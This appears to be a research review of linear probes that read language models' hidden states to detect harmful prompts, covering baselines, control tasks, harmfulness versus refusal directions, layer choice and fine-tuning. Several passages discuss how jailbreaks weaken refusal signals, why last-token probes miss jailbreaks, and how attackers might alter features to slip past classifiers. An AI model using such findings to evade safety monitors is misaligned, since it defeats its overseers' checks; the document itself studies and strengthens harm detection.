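Suppose half of all prompts are harmful. Without seeing a prompt, the best prediction is a 50% chance of harm, which gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit. If the best linear classifier on word counts reduces this to 0.6 bits and the best one on hidden states reduces it to 0.3, the word counts contain 0.4 bits of usable information and the hidden states contain 0.7. The model's layers have made another 0.3 bits usable by a linear classifier. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that features can only make existing information more usable, not create new information.

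A probe's score is therefore informative only when compared with that of an equally simple classifier that uses only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* makes this comparison on XSTest, which has 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful ones that contain the same alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in a question about a Python process and in one about a person. The paper tested each probe on types of question missing from its training data. On four base models, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, a logistic regression on short sequences of characters. A linear probe on these hidden states can therefore separate harmful prompts from harmless ones considerably better than vocabulary alone allows.

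On 2,474 prompts from OR-Bench and Alpaca, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, so they had partly learned to detect how harmful a prompt sounds.

### How much the head learns by itself

A large head with enough training data can learn a task even when the representation helps little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their main task was to label each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No language model could have learned these labels, so a head can succeed only by memorising them.

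| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and treat a high value as a sign that the score reflects the representation. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because its vectors make it easier to identify the word.

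The open question in harm detection is how much of the work of detecting harm the model has already done, and a deliberately weak head is better suited to answering it. Pimentel and colleagues object that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can build, because learning a task and extracting information about it are the same thing. This is right for measuring how much information a representation contains, but in harm detection the text already sets that amount.

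Researchers could run a control task for harm by giving each topic, such as cooking or chemistry, a random label, training the head on those labels, and testing it on new prompts about the same topics. A high score would show that the head can memorise which topics the training data treats as harmful. SIREN's head probably can do this, because it has millions of weights and a large training set. Its accuracy is good evidence that the classifier works but weaker evidence about what the underlying model had learned.

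Experiments with very few labels are more informative. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to only 200 labelled prompts. The smallest model in the study represents each token with 896 numbers, which is enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any 200 points, whatever their labels. A perfect fit to the training prompts would therefore not show that the direction detects harm. But the direction also ranked new prompts well, and a classifier can't learn much about harm from 200 labels unless the vectors already make it easy to find.

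### Models without safety training

Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that a model's representation of harm doesn't depend on safety training, since base models, which have only learned to predict text, have it too. The study compared three versions of four small models: the base model, the chat model built from it, and a copy of the chat model that can no longer refuse. The direction's AUROC was high in all 12 models, and within each family the three versions differed by at most 0.013. The AUROCs of the chat models and their copies without refusal differed by at most 0.003.

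Pretraining is therefore the most likely source of whatever the direction detects. Base models may still have been exposed to safety norms, since their training text describes crimes, laws and online abuse, and by now it probably includes many conversations in which a chatbot refuses a request.

The test is also too easy to show that the direction detects harm itself. XSTest's harmless questions were easier to distinguish from harmful prompts than ordinary Alpaca instructions were, even though they contain alarming words that should make them harder to distinguish. Against AdvBench's harmful prompts, the average AUROC was 0.998 with XSTest as the harmless set and 0.992 with Alpaca, and the other two harmful datasets gave the same order. This may be because XSTest consists of questions and AdvBench of commands. The matched questions in XSTest avoid this problem, and the probes that beat text-only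 classifiers on them were also trained on base models, so those results are better evidence that pretraining produces more than sensitivity to alarming words.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A chatbot's hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests partly because the chatbot is about to refuse the harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in 13 chat models that erasing one direction from the hidden states stopped most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga can be dangerous. That answer alone doesn't show whether the direction made the model classify yoga as harmful or only made it refuse.

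Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether a chatbot represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. They compared hidden states at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the fixed text that follows it and tells the chatbot to begin its reply. To find out what each position tracks, they used cases where the chatbot answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When the chatbot accepted a harmful request, the hidden state at the end of the request was close to those of other harmful requests, but the hidden state at the end of the fixed text was close to those of harmless requests it accepted.

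The clusters could still reflect vocabulary, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model's representations. They gave the chatbot a harmless request and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The effects would not have differed in this way if both directions simply made the chatbot more likely to say no or disrupted it in some general way.

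Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a chatbot to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. This suggests a practical reason to read the chatbot's hidden states at the end of the request. On one chatbot, their classifier caught 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. However, the classifier did worse than Llama Guard 3 on Llorente-Saguer's plain requests. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes the chatbot to couple the two signals, so it is more likely to refuse when it recognises harm.

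The distinction may also explain why last-token probes miss jailbreaks. In Doda's tests, the score was usually high at the harmful request and low by the last token. On plain requests, Llorente-Saguer got the best results from the end of the chat format, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal information. A developer who tests only plain requests could therefore choose the position that a jailbreak affects most.

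### More than one direction

The harm direction depends on how the tokens are pooled, though researchers often write as if there were only one. Llorente-Saguer compared two pooling rules at the same layer of four chat models. One takes the highest value in each dimension across all tokens, and the other uses only the last token. The resulting directions were 73° apart on average. Two random directions in a space of 896 dimensions would almost always be within a few degrees of 90°, so these two are related, but only weakly.

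Both directions nevertheless rank prompts well. The max-pooled direction had an average AUROC of 0.990 on max-pooled vectors and 0.983 on last-token vectors. The last-token direction had 0.991 on last-token vectors and 0.940 on max-pooled vectors. This is possible because many features change together when a prompt is harmful. Suppose harmful prompts raise both a feature for weapons and a feature for secrecy. A direction based mostly on weapons can then differ considerably from one based mostly on secrecy and still rank most prompts alike.

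Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction from the hidden states and fitted a new classifier. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 on last-token vectors but changed by at most 0.02 on max-pooled vectors, so the max-pooled classifier hardly depends on the last-token direction. But a max-pooled vector combines numbers from different tokens, and the model never computes that vector at any one place. The 73° angle shows that there are several ways to detect harm from the same layer, but it doesn't show that the model has two separate features for harm.

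A related test seems to show that, for any one pooling rule, harm lies along a single direction. When Llorente-Saguer removed the max-pooled direction from max-pooled vectors, a new classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.598. Much of that drop follows from the arithmetic. The direction w is the difference between the average harmful vector and the average harmless one, scaled to length 1, and removing it replaces each vector x with

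x′ = x − (x · w) w

Afterwards, the two groups have exactly the same average on the training prompts. A linear classifier can then do little to separate them, even if the original difference came from fifty separate features. The result therefore doesn't show whether harm is one feature or many.

Different kinds of harm seem to have partly different directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fits a separate linear probe to each of 55 subcategories of harm and reports high test accuracy at most layers. But each probe had only 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts, of which about two were used for the final test. The 55 directions may exist, but accuracy on such a small test is poor evidence for them.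 If harm does consist of many partly separate features, a head trained on violence and hate speech won't necessarily detect fraud.

### Middle layers and few neurons

SIREN trains linear probes at each layer of a model. In Qwen3-4B, Jiao and colleagues found that the probes' average F1 peaked at about 79 in the middle layers and was lower at the last layer. The complete system, which combines all the layers, scored about 8 points higher. Jiao and colleagues conclude that each layer contributes something different and that guard models lose information by using only the last one.

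The 8-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of combining layers, because SIREN also replaces the linear probe with an MLP. Testing an MLP on the best single layer would show how much each change contributes. Sim and Park came closer to isolating the effect. They used a linear classifier to combine linear scores from all layers, which raised AUROC by only 0.013. Fine-tuning can also teach a guard model to carry useful information from the middle layers to the last one, so guard models don't simply lose that information.

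In Llama 3.2 1B, SIREN needed only 1.75% of the numbers to come within two points of its best F1. Even the strictest setting that Jiao and colleagues tried scored 81.1, compared with a best of 85.8. That a sparse set of neurons is enough is a safer conclusion than theirs, that safety information is concentrated in such a set. When two numbers contain nearly the same signal, an L1 penalty usually keeps one and pushes the other's weight to zero, so a number that SIREN drops may be just as informative as one it keeps. To test whether the selected numbers are more informative than the rest, one head could be trained on an equally small random selection and another on only the numbers that SIREN discarded.

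Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, looked for the layer that best separates safe from unsafe text in each of eight models. At every layer, they fitted a direction to 500 examples, then chose the layer with the best AUROC on 100 others. Usually many layers were almost equally good. In Llama 3.2 3B, every layer from the ninth to the last had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on texts about education. On social media, the AUROC peaked at 0.92 in the middle layers and fell to 0.89 by the last, a pattern similar to SIREN's. For prompt injection, the last layer was as good as any.

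The results also include a useful baseline that the paper doesn't discuss. BERT has 12 layers, but the charts give 13 scores for it. The extra score must be for the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has combined information from different words. The table gives AUROC.

| Texts | BERT, before its first layer | BERT, best layer | Llama 3.2 3B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
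| Human resources | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Social media | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

On the first four sets, BERT's layers added at most 0.01 to the score of a linear classifier using only the words, so a high score on them is little evidence that a model has learned what is harmful. But on implicit hate speech, which rarely contains obvious slurs, BERT's layers added 0.06, and Llama's best layer scored higher still.

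Llama's scores before its first layer are close to chance, at 0.52 to 0.65, probably because Ermellino and colleagues used only the last token there, which at that point contains no information about the rest of the text. The steep rise over Llama's early layers may then mostly reflect information from earlier words reaching the last token, rather than the model detecting harm. Also pooling over all the tokens when comparing layers would help separate these two effects.

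Ermellino and colleagues suggest that a single linear direction only partly captures implicit hate speech. Limited training data could also explain some of the shortfall. On one encoder, increasing the training set from 250 to 5,000 examples per class raised the linear classifier's F1 from 72.9 to 78.4. On Llama 3.2 3B, the same increase added only about one point.

### What fine-tuning adds

The results on frozen and fine-tuned classifiers have at least three possible explanations. Fine-tuning a guard may mainly teach it a harm policy and how to turn existing features into a verdict. It may also build features that the original model lacked. Or much of the success of both kinds of classifier may come from surface cues, such as alarming words and the style of a dataset.

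If fine-tuning mainly teaches a policy and a readout, the same head should perform about equally well on a model before and after guard training. SIREN's head nearly does, scoring less than one point higher on the guards' hidden states than on the general models'. Heads on Llama Guard's hidden states also outperform the model's own verdicts, and retraining only the last layer of Anthropic's model gave most of the benefit of full fine-tuning. In each case, the layers below the readout already contained most of the information the classifier needed.

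Other kinds of fine-tuning also largely preserve the harm signal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied probes from four base models to chat models and reasoning models. The reasoning models had been fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples selected with the help of a stronger model. Fine-tuning rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

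The rotation did little damage because the old direction still captures most of the distance between the two groups. If a direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the share captured is cos θ. At 30° this is 87%, so groups 4 units apart along the new direction are still 3.5 units apart along the old one. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the rotation alone would predict. Directions fitted to 38 labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the training doesn't seem to have affected the harm direction in particular.

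The Gemma family is an exception. In Llorente-Saguer's study, chat training rotated Gemma 3's harm direction by 73°. A direction from the base model caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model at a 1% false-positive rate. Harm was still easy to detect with a direction fitted to the chat model, which caught 75.1%. The paper on transferred probes reviews a study in which a dictionary of features learned from an earlier base Gemma also described its chat version poorly, although the same method worked well on Mistral 7B. Nobody has explained why Gemma differs.

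The evidence that fine-tuning builds new features is strongest for weaker models, such as the Snowflake encoder in LionGuard 2's pilot, which fine-tuning probably helped a lot. The evidence for large models is less direct. Full fine-tuning beat linear probes on the same model in both studies that allow the comparison, but the probes' much weaker readout could also explain the gap. Anthropic's probe and guards made different mistakes, which would fit new features, but the difference could also arise because the guards were smaller models.

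A better test would use a harm policy that the guard was not trained on. Developers could label a few thousand texts under that policy, then train the same head on the original model and on the guard. The head should do clearly better on the guard if guard training built generally useful features, and about equally well or worse if the training mainly taught one policy.

Surface cues explain much of the success on easy benchmarks. BERT's word vectors are almost as good as its best layer, and Wang and colleagues' word-count classifier did nearly as well as their probes on familiar data. Cues don't explain the results on XSTest's matched questions, where the probes clearly beat text-only classifiers. Cues affect both designs, since the fine-tuned ShieldGemma also did much worse when harmless questions contained alarming words. They also make every other comparison harder to interpret, because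 when words are enough to classify most texts correctly, a frozen model and a fine-tuned guard will get similar scores even if one has far better features for the remaining texts.

The view that fine-tuning mainly supplies a policy and a readout is best supported for large general models, but most of the evidence comes from broad distinctions between harmful and harmless English text. The view is much less certain for subtle harms, languages the model handles poorly, and a company's own rules, because pretraining is less likely to have produced features for them.

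### Decodable information and the model's own use of it

A probe can extract information that the model never uses. Fomin's classifier, for example, could usually identify from a Llama model's hidden states which dataset a prompt came from. Whether a prompt comes from AdvBench is irrelevant to the chatbot's task, but the model computes features such as length, tone and topic for other purposes, and together these reveal the source. A probe for harm could work the same way.

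To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and watch what the model does. Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did this by changing hidden states and letting the chatbot continue from them. Ermellino and colleagues also present a causal test, but they put the changed vector back into the probe instead of the model. They take an unsafe text's hidden state x and subtract a multiple α of the probe's own direction. If the probe's original score was s = w · x + b, the new score is

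s′ = s − α‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score must fall below zero once α exceeds s/‖w‖, so every text will eventually change from "unsafe" to "safe". Subtracting a random direction has little effect, because in a space with so many dimensions it is almost perpendicular to w. A probe trained to recognise AdvBench would pass the same test. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the direction plays a causal part in the model's decisions.

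Chatbots modified so that they can no longer refuse still have hidden states that separate harmful from harmless requests as well as the original chatbots' do, even though they answer both. The information no longer leads to refusal, but it may still affect other behaviour, such as the chatbot's answer when someone asks whether a request is harmful.

An operator who only wants to filter text can use a feature that the chatbot ignores, as long as it continues to accompany harmful content. Whether the chatbot uses the feature could matter more against attackers. An attacker may be able to change an unused feature without affecting the chatbot's answer, while suppressing one that the chatbot needs to understand the request will probably make the answer worse. A high AUROC doesn't show which kind of feature a probe relies on, so finding out requires an experiment that intervenes in the chatbot.
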